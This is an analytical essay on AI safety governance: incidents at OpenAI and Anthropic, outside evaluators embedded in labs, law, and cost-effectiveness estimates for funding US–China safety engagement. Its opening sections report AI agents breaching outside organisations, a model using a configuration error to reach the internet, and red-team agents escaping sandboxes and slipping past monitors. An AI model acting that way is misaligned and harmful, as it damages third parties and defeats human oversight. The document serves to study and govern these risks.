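OpenAI says in its defence that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The claim is convenient for OpenAI, but Anthropic's record supports it. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two causes, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

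In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. Some got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws they used and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

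#### What published standards did not prevent

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed safety policies, which no Chinese developer had done, but their agents still broke into other people's computers. One explanation is that the policies are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. On loss of control, the policies mostly described research that the companies hoped to do.

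Another explanation is that companies and outside testers checked at the wrong time. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, during development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

The estimate that better practice might remove 40–60% of the loss-of-control risk at Chinese developers assumed that the best practice anywhere works fairly well. If the best practice is what OpenAI and Anthropic had in July 2026, the lower end is more plausible, and even that may be too high.

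The leading developers also look worse than their rivals in the published record, largely because they looked for these incidents and reported them. No major Chinese developer has disclosed a similar incident, but Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox shows that at least one Chinese model is capable of it. Chinese companies may have had fewer incidents, or they may not be looking for them.

### What outsiders changed

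Outside researchers have the clearest record when they find a specific fault. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes.

Outside review has changed documents too. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. An appendix lists the differences between the two versions, so readers can trace which of METR's opinions changed and why. A better risk report doesn't make a model safer by itself.

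#### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest change is that outside evaluators now work inside the companies while models are still in training. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results.

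OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its plan to send six people for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their own safeguards, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

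These groups have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In many cases OpenAI approves the members of each team (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

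Apollo did win one important right. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

SE Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and argues that METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, has too few people, and has only the authority Anthropic grants it, which Anthropic can withdraw. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading on this last point, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

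Evaluators without authority can still tell the public things it wouldn't otherwise learn. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration, which is probably the part a regulator would most want to read.

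#### Law and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older public nuisance and unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta wants better monitoring, secure test environments and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. That is negligible for OpenAI, so a court order on how it runs its tests would matter far more.

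The White House accord of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at six companies (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The administration and the companies added deadlines on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to check within weeks whether the companies have met at least the first deadline, whereas the Seoul commitments let Chinese signatories delay for more than a year.

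#### Comparing the two records

The Western record gives funders much better evidence of what a grant achieved. METR and Redwood identified a fault, and OpenAI said it had fixed it. In China, the clearest effect came from a government rule, and no outside researcher can point to a similar exchange with a Chinese developer.

The causes of the bigger Western changes are less clear. OpenAI let in outside evaluators after an embarrassing attack, a rival's pledge, a subpoena from California and the accord, all within four months. OpenAI cites the accord, but a company would rather credit an agreement it signed at the White House than legal pressure. Funders who had supported METR and Apollo for years can fairly claim that these groups were ready when the companies needed them, but not that they caused the companies to open up.

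More money could help train investigators, who are scarce. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators got six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often wrong or overconfident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what a company chooses to provide to audits that could rule out serious deception. It describes the top two levels as technically infeasible today, and calls on philanthropists to pay for research that would make them possible and to fund independent checks on auditors.

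### Whether Western methods reach Chinese developers

The two good examples of copying, the industry commitments of December 2024 and Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing, drew mainly on an intergovernmental summit and a government testing institute. Neither case shows Chinese companies copying what OpenAI or Anthropic does internally.

No public document shows Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai adopting a leading company's safety method. The closest case is Z.ai's two-week test of GLM-5.3 with vetted partners, which resembles the restricted access that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their best hacking models. Z.ai may have copied them, but it could also have come up with the idea itself when facing the same problem, or got it from a conversation with its regulator.

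Similar official documents are also weak evidence. Version 3.0 of China's governance framework covers several of the dangers that worry Amodei and calls for developers to check safety during training. But it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to monitor that training, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms when it offers a service to the public, but no outsider has a continuing role inside the lab.

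Embedded evaluators are therefore a good test of the copying argument. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced them in the autumn of 2026, when China had nothing like them, so if a Chinese developer adopts something similar within a year or two, imitation will be the most likely cause. CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory might serve as the evaluator. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can make copying more likely with little effort by publishing their contracts, access rules and procedures for settling disputes as well as their findings.

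Copying Western safety practices can also spread their weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. If Chinese developers adopted this approach, every company could point to another to justify lowering its own standards.

### China as a reason not to slow down

Anthropic's policy already refers to its competitors. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead. The White House makes a similar argument about the country as a whole. Trump has said that the United States can't allow China to take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

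Whether Americans would feel freer to slow down if Chinese developers became more careful depends on what they are afraid of. Some fear that a reckless Chinese developer would cause a disaster, and better practice in China would address that fear directly. Others fear the Chinese government having the best AI, and a careful Chinese developer in the lead would frighten them just as much.

A rough calculation with invented numbers separates the fear of worse safety practice from the fear of political loss. Suppose a pause would cut a leading developer's catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese developer taking the lead by 10 points. Suppose also that a Chinese lead would add 15 points of catastrophic risk through worse safety practice, and that the decision-maker considers the political loss as bad as another 10. The pause would then do harm equivalent to 10%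 × (15 + 10) = 2.5 points, more than the 2 it saves. If better Chinese practice reduced the 15 to 5, the harm would fall to 1.5 points and the pause would be worthwhile. But an official who rates the political loss at 25 would reject the pause even if Chinese developers were as safe as Anthropic, because the political loss alone would contribute 2.5 points.

Better practice in China helps only with people whose political fears are moderate and who can verify the improvement. Published test results and visible delays would influence them more than a signed commitment, which would have little effect after the Seoul summit.

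It would also have little effect on Anthropic's rule, which depends on how capable competitors are, not how careful. Anthropic's closest competitors are American. OpenAI is about level with it, while the best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind. Chinese practice therefore matters to Anthropic's decision mainly if the American companies first agree to slow down. Amodei has called for such coordination.

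Some people who argue that safety rules would make America lose the AI race to China don't act as if they believe it. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the example of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who opposed safety rules while working to loosen controls on chip sales to China. Better safety practice at DeepSeek would not persuade someone who mainly dislikes regulation to accept safety rules.

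The rivalry affects Beijing's attitude too. Amodei's plan for slowing down also includes blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of model weights. When Reuters asked about the plan on 14 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety, which seems very likely.

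#### What safety rules cost the leaders

Alexander mainly argues that the rules under discussion cost too little to endanger the American lead. He estimated that testing for dangerous abilities might cost OpenAI $25 million, about 0.1% of the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including staff and delay, might be ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. With ten times China's computing power and a total cost of 2%, American companies could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

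The formula from the discussion of compute controls converts this into time, with each doubling of the computing ratio equal to 3.25 months. The table's figures are illustrative and start from a tenfold American advantage.

| Change | New compute ratio | Lead lost without copying | Lead lost if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 | 3 days | 1–2 days |
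| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Safety rules double the cost | 5 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Washington allows large chip sales to China | 2 | 7.5 months | 3.8 months |

The last row uses Alexander's figure for the effect of chip sales, which is far larger than that of any safety bill he discusses. Even if the bills' effect were five times his estimate, they would delay the leaders by about two weeks.

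Pauses set a developer back more because they take calendar time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 12–20% of a lead of four to seven months. The actual loss was at most that, because the first pause covered only one kind of training and a follower that relies on distillation also has to wait when the leader has nothing new to copy. OpenAI accepted this loss even though Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 only four days before OpenAI made its August pause public. Rivalry with China evidently doesn't prevent short pauses after a frightening incident. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead, so competition with China is a serious argument against one that long.

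Alexander also thinks safety rules might protect the American lead. Rules that keep an AI from escaping a data centre also keep spies out, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. He thinks American seriousness about safety might also strengthen advocates of caution in China, who are likewise told that their country will lose the race. The security argument is solid, since stolen weights would quickly erase a lead. The claim about Chinese politics is a guess, though an attractive one, because it would mean that careful practice at American developers helps safety researchers in China even when nobody there copies it.

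## Estimating where the next dollar or hour does most

A workshop with Chinese standards drafters, an outside test at OpenAI and a study of chip smuggling work so differently that anyone choosing between them needs a common unit. One option is the share of all catastrophic AI risk over the next five years that each would remove:

gain = *s* × *m* × *d* − *h*

- *s* is the share of the risk that passes through a group of developers.
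- *m* is the part of that share that better safety practice would remove.
- *d* is the chance, added by the spending, that the better practice comes about.
- *h* is the expected harm from leaks or a backlash.

A gain of 0.001 removes a thousandth of the total risk. If the total were 10%, that would be 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000 of preventing a catastrophe. A 2% chance of achieving the whole improvement counts the same as achieving 2% of it for certain.

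*d* counts only what the spending adds, which makes it harder to choose topics for dialogues. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which China and the United States already have common ground. A dialogue on such a topic is more likely to end in agreement, but the governments are also more likely to act on the topic without the dialogue.

### A tie with invented inputs

As an invented example, suppose a funder has $10 million to spend in one year on either Chinese or leading developers, and leaks and backlash are not a concern.

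| Group | *s* | *m* | *d* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| Leading developers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |

The leading developers account for four times as much risk as Chinese developers. Spending on either group is expected to reduce risk equally only because the money is four times as likely to change practice in China.

The 0.15 is cautious. The earlier estimate attributed 13–40% of global risk to misuse of Chinese developers' downloadable models and loss of control over their own systems, taken together. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.3 gives 4.5%, the bottom of the range for how much risk better practice in China could remove. Using the middle of that range, 14%, would triple the Chinese gain to 0.0028.

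The 0.02 is optimistic. The evidence on what has changed safety practice so far suggests that foreign engagement might close 2% to 12% of the gap over five years, or an average of 0.4% to 2.4% a year. If a year of engagement costs about $10 million (a guess, since nobody publishes a total for present spending), another $10 million spent equally well would close about another 0.4% to 2.4%. At the middle of that range, 1.4%, the gain at Chinese developers is about 0.0006, a third less than the leaders' gain.

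There is no similar estimate for the leading developers. METR and Redwood Research found faults that OpenAI says it then fixed, so grants to outside testers can lead to fixes, but the half-percent figure is a guess.

### A smaller or larger share, and the harm that cancels the gain

People disagree more openly about *s* than about the other inputs, so the table below varies *s* to show how much it matters, keeping *m* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.02. The last column gives the probability of a serious leak at which the expected harm would cancel the gain, assuming such a leak would add 2% to the total risk.

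| Share of risk through Chinese developers | Gain | Compared with leading developers | Chance of a serious leak that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | A third | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.0009 | Equal | 4.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.0018 | Double | 9% |

A funder who thinks the share is 0.05 should fund work in China only if the money is at least twelve times likelier to change practice there. At 0.15, the two options are equal if the work in China does no harm, and any harm makes the leaders the better choice. At 0.30, the work in China is the better choice until *h* reaches 0.0009, which corresponds to a 4.5% chance of a serious leak.

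That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that the leaders' *h* is zero. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, from Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, points out that training models on human feedback may improve safety but also makes them more useful. A grant for safety research in California can speed up the leaders in the same way.

*h* depends more on the kind of engagement than on the country. As the discussion of shared evaluations showed, a joint hacking test gives each side the other's best attacks, and a 4.5% chance that some of them help the wrong people seems quite possible. A workshop on the definition of an AI incident seems very unlikely to carry a similar risk. *h* is therefore a good reason to avoid certain subjects, but only a weak one to avoid engagement altogether.

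A backlash can do damage even if nothing leaks. If a scandal ended all foreign engagement for five years, as the Los Alamos affair ended the nuclear laboratories' exchange, it would eliminate the whole 2% to 12% that engagement might achieve. At the midpoint of 7%, the loss is 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.07, or about 0.003. A project with a 10% chance of causing such a scandal therefore has an *h* of 0.0003, a third of the gain in the example.

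### The second ten million

Diminishing returns probably matter more than any of these adjustments. The formula gives a single number for $10 million, but the next $10 million would buy less, and returns fall quickly in a tiny field.

This estimate uses the invented budgets from the opening comparison of causes: $10 million a year for work on Chinese developers and $1 billion for work on the leaders. The estimate assumes that each doubling of a field's budget produces the same improvement. The first extra $10 million doubles the China budget, but the second raises it only from $20 million to $30 million and produces 58% as much improvement. The table gives gains in ten-thousandths of the total risk.

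| | First $10 million | Second $10 million | Third $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers, *s* = 0.05 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Chinese developers, *s* = 0.15 | 9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Chinese developers, *s* = 0.30 | 18 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Leading developers, *s* = 0.6 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

At a share of 0.15, the best split is about $4 million for China and the rest for the leaders, because the first few million in China do better than average. At 0.30, the best amount for China is about $19 million. At 0.05 it is nothing, since the existing $10 million is already too much. On most reasonable inputs the best amount is small, even for someone who believes that a lot of risk passes through China.

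Under the same assumption, the example is already pessimistic about access to China. Doubling the China budget produces an improvement of 0.02, while doubling the leaders' budget would produce about 0.35, or 17 times as much. That factor of 17 accounts for the legal barriers, the closed companies and the shortage of suitable people. Someone who thinks work in China is 50 times less tractable should stay out, while someone who thinks it is only 5 times less tractable should spend a good deal more.

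The smooth curve overstates what a sudden $10 million would achieve. The money can't produce more people with the right skills and contacts within a year, so it would go to conferences instead.

### When one option changes another

The formula treats each option as if the others stood still, but they affect each other.

Stricter chip controls would probably lower both *s* and *d* for work in China. The share *s* would fall because Chinese models would lag further behind, and the chance of success *d* may fall because Chinese officials would grow more suspicious. If controls cut *s* from 0.15 to 0.12 and *d* from 0.02 to 0.015, the gain from engagement would drop 40%, to 0.00054.

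Controls also remove risk directly. The formula covers this if *m* is the share of the risk that a longer delay removes. Suppose the one to three extra months that strict enforcement might add remove a tenth of the risk from Chinese developers. For a government that can decide to enforce the rules, *d* is near 1, so the gain is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, about 40 times the loss to engagement.

A foundation can only pay for analysis and tools that make enforcement more likely. To match the 0.0009 from the other options, its $10 million would have to raise the chance of strict enforcement by 6 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from research, because trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying also influence what Washington does. Cheap work, such as a good comment on the November rule, can still be worthwhile.

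Chinese developers may copy safety improvements from the leading developers, but this adds less to the value of funding the leaders than its supporters hope. If Chinese companies copied every improvement the funder paid for at OpenAI or Anthropic, that value would rise by 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.005, or about 0.0002, which is a quarter more. If they copied a tenth of the improvements, it would rise by 2.5%. The lower figure seems closer, since nobody has documented such copying yet.

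### Contacts in a crisis that may never come

Founders Pledge lists seven ways in which unofficial dialogue can help, and the formula covers only some of them. It omits, for example, keeping a channel open through political changes and having a back channel during a crisis, which are unrelated to how Moonshot tests its models.

One of its examples is the Soviet response after the Nixon administration gave up biological weapons. Soviet leaders apparently thought the decision was a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, wrote that his side had no doubt American offensive work continued, even without concrete evidence. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more exchange between experts might have prevented this, which is possible, though a government that distrusts a treaty may also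 distrust foreign scientists.

A rough estimate of the value of crisis contacts also relies on invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance in the next five years of a serious AI incident that Washington and Beijing interpret differently, and a 5% chance that such an incident ends in catastrophe. If contacts cut the second chance by a fiftieth, they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.0001. That is 0.001 of a total AI risk of 10%, slightly more than the entire gain from changing developers' practice. So crisis contacts could double the case for dialogue, or add almost nothing if the governments' own incident channel works.

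The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026, and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the US and China. 72% supported AI-specific confidence-building measures on nuclear weapons, such as notifications and agreed limits. Nearly all the government experience respondents reported was in American agencies, so the survey provides little evidence about whether Beijing would use such measures.

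Unofficial contacts seem to survive political changes better than official ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts them with climate cooperation, which depended on presidential sponsorship and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. Foundations and universities can keep research on AI governance going without that sponsorship. But lasting contacts are only useful if the people involved can reach someone in power when needed, and a funder has to check that separately.

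### What surveys and published rankings compare

An expert survey would be a useful check on all these invented numbers, provided it asked the right question.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), came closest to such an estimate. In October and November 2022 the think tank contacted 229 people it considered knowledgeable about governing advanced AI, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single project. Rethink Priorities lets people read a summary of the results but asks them to follow its policy on sharing it, so the results can't settle a public argument. The results also predate DeepSeek's R1, the agent break-ins and most of the chip rules.

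IAPS's *Expert Survey* used a similar method but covered only technical research, not diplomacy or export rules. It asked 53 specialists to rate subsets of 105 research areas on importance and tractability, which correspond roughly to *s* × *m* and *d*. Researchers could make a proper comparison by copying this design, adding dialogue, shared testing and chip enforcement to the list, and attaching a fixed sum of money to each item.

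*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks risks but not remedies. It reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and could revise their ratings after reading each other's anonymous reasons. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other into unsafe releases) at 16.6% over five years if nothing changed. With "pragmatic mitigations", that estimate fell below 10%, while the estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%.

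The panel apparently thought racing was one of the more fixable problems. That is mildly encouraging for people who want the US and China to talk, but it doesn't show that talking is the way to fix racing. The study's definition of catastrophe also includes any loss over $100 billion, a much lower threshold than most funders of this work have in mind.

Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that foreign policy experts saw a US–China agreement as the most likely route to binding rules on AI by 2035. More than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These answers are forecasts, and a likely event may happen without a grant. The forecasts do support preparing texts in advance, because after an accident governments will use whatever is ready.

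In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, lists eleven priorities. He looks for actions that seem good, or at least neutral, on many different views, and avoids taking sides in a zero-sum competition. Dialogue between Chinese and Western researchers falls under his fourth priority, preparing for a strategic slowdown, because a pause would have to include China. Most of the other priorities that concern developers, such as faster alignment research, outside testing and better security, apply first to the leading companies. He does not estimate how much a dollar would achieve in each.

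80,000 Hours lists China-related work as "sometimes recommended", for people with an especially good personal fit. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) calls unofficial dialogue "one of the most cost-effective approaches" in its field, but it was describing Founders Pledge's own $200,000 grant to INHR, which runs such dialogues.

None of these surveys and lists directly compares engagement with Chinese developers, work on the leading developers and chip controls. Anyone deciding today has to estimate the inputs themselves, and should not favor one option over another because of a twofold difference or less.

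### A funder

A funder should use its first grant mainly to learn about *d*, the least certain input. For example, using invented numbers, a funder might think there is a 30% chance that a particular group can reach the people who write China's rules. If it can, there is a 60% chance that one of those people responds in writing to its work within 18 months. If it can't, the chance is 5%.

A response would raise the probability that the group has real access from 30% to 84%, and no response would lower it to 15%. If the example's value of 0.02 for *d* assumed the 30%, *d* would become about 0.056 after a response and 0.01 without one. More money would then gain 0.0025 after a response, well ahead of the leaders, and less than 0.0005 without one, well behind them.

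A sensible first commitment is about $500,000 over two years. It could pay one specialist's salary and fund two small workshops in a country that both sides can easily travel to. The aim would be to draft a definition of an AI incident and a threshold for reporting one. This amount is in line with other funders' grants. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to an AI dialogue organised by Brookings and later coordinated a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment that included dialogues on extreme risks from frontier AI. One per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would be $10 million, more than the field could use well in a year.

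The funder should pay for the same people to meet repeatedly and in person. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more frankly afterwards, frequently over a drink. Organisers have an interest in justifying what they spend on hotels, but their account is believable, and a cheaper video call would probably produce only the prepared statements.

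Some conditions take little money or time. Christian Ruhl, who leads Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophic risks, advises organisers to put dangerous topics off limits and to ask for evidence for claims about capabilities. If none is provided, the briefing to officials should mention that.

An early sign of progress would be written comments on the draft from a Chinese standards drafter or state tester, or a request for the draft from an official on either side. Informal praise doesn't count. The funder should stop if 18 months pass without such a response, if the influential Chinese participants stop coming, or if anyone shares material from the off-limits list. The money should then go to the leading developers, where the example suggests it would do about twice as much good.

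### A technical researcher

The researcher is deciding how to spend years of work, so the comparison depends on the person. In the example, *s* × *m* is 0.18 for the leading developers and 0.045 for the Chinese ones, so a year of China-related work is worthwhile only for someone at least four times as likely to change practice at the Chinese developers as at the leading ones. A machine-learning engineer who doesn't speak Mandarin almost certainly doesn't meet that condition.

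That engineer can still choose work that both groups could use. A test or monitoring tool that might spread to every developer has an *s* × *m* of 0.225, a quarter more than one that only the leaders can use. Methods for checking claims about AI systems are a good candidate because Bucknall and colleagues found them among the safer things to share with a rival. They mention the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests and helped advance arms control. Todd argues that no pause will be practical until each side can check that the other is observing it, so this work is useful even if no Chinese developer adopts it.

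A researcher could start by spending six months on an open test of whether monitors notice when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. The researcher would run it on a downloadable Chinese model and a Western one, publish the instructions in both languages, and send the results to the developers before publishing them. An early sign of success would be outside use, such as a Chinese institute reproducing the scores or a company reporting them with a new model. If nobody outside the researcher's circle has used the test after a year, it would be time to work directly with a leading developer or an evaluator such as METR instead. Another reason to stop would be if companies want the tool mainly because it makes their agents better at coding.

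The choice is different for someone with fluent Mandarin and contacts in Beijing. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese citizenship matters most in roles close to the Chinese government and usually doesn't matter in coordination work, where a mix of nationalities helps. China's K visa, launched in October 2025, lets foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly. A sensible start is a project of about six months with a group like Concordia AI, before a longer stay that could leave an American unable to get or keep a security clearance. The project is going well if someone asks the researcher to comment on a draft standard or a company's test plan.

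Joining a Chinese developer is riskier, because the work may just make its models better. 80,000 Hours recommends it where the leadership already cares about the risks, since changing attitudes from inside is hard. A researcher should leave if the job shifts from safety to improving performance, or if the company won't act on test results or publish them.

### A government

Governments have the best chance of changing practice at every Chinese developer at once, because companies in China follow binding rules. If talks leave Beijing 2 percentage points more likely to make all its developers adopt better practice, they are worth as much as the funder's $10 million in the example, and they require a few salaries and some time in meetings.

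The United States should commit staff first. Four or five people from CAISI could work full-time on the incident channel for a year to agree on what counts as an incident, who answers and how fast. They could then run a drill in which, at an agreed hour, each side receives a notice that an agent has broken into a hospital's network and records how long it takes to reach someone able to order the operator to shut the agent down. The drill reveals nothing about anyone's models, so its *h* is close to zero.

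Britain doesn't control sales of Nvidia's chips, but its AISI could offer a developer like Z.ai private test results before the company's next release.

Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance are a poor sign of success. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects examples going back to 2017, including Xi's call in July 2026 for early warning and emergency response systems. A better sign would be a named Chinese contact with technical knowledge and authority who answers during the drill. A Chinese rule requiring developers to report runaway agents would be better still.

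Washington should cut the team back if Beijing sends no technical people to two rounds in a row or makes every technical step conditional on chips. It should keep the phone line either way, because it costs almost nothing and would matter most when relations are at their worst.

The formula can also help evaluate a trade of chips for safety. In the example, strict controls remove 0.015 of the total risk, while a deal in which every Chinese developer adopted the best practice would remove 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. On these numbers alone, Washington should accept the deal if it thinks Beijing is more than one-third likely to carry it out. In practice it should demand better odds, because lifting the controls would also raise *s*, and chips already delivered can't be taken back if Beijing breaks its word.
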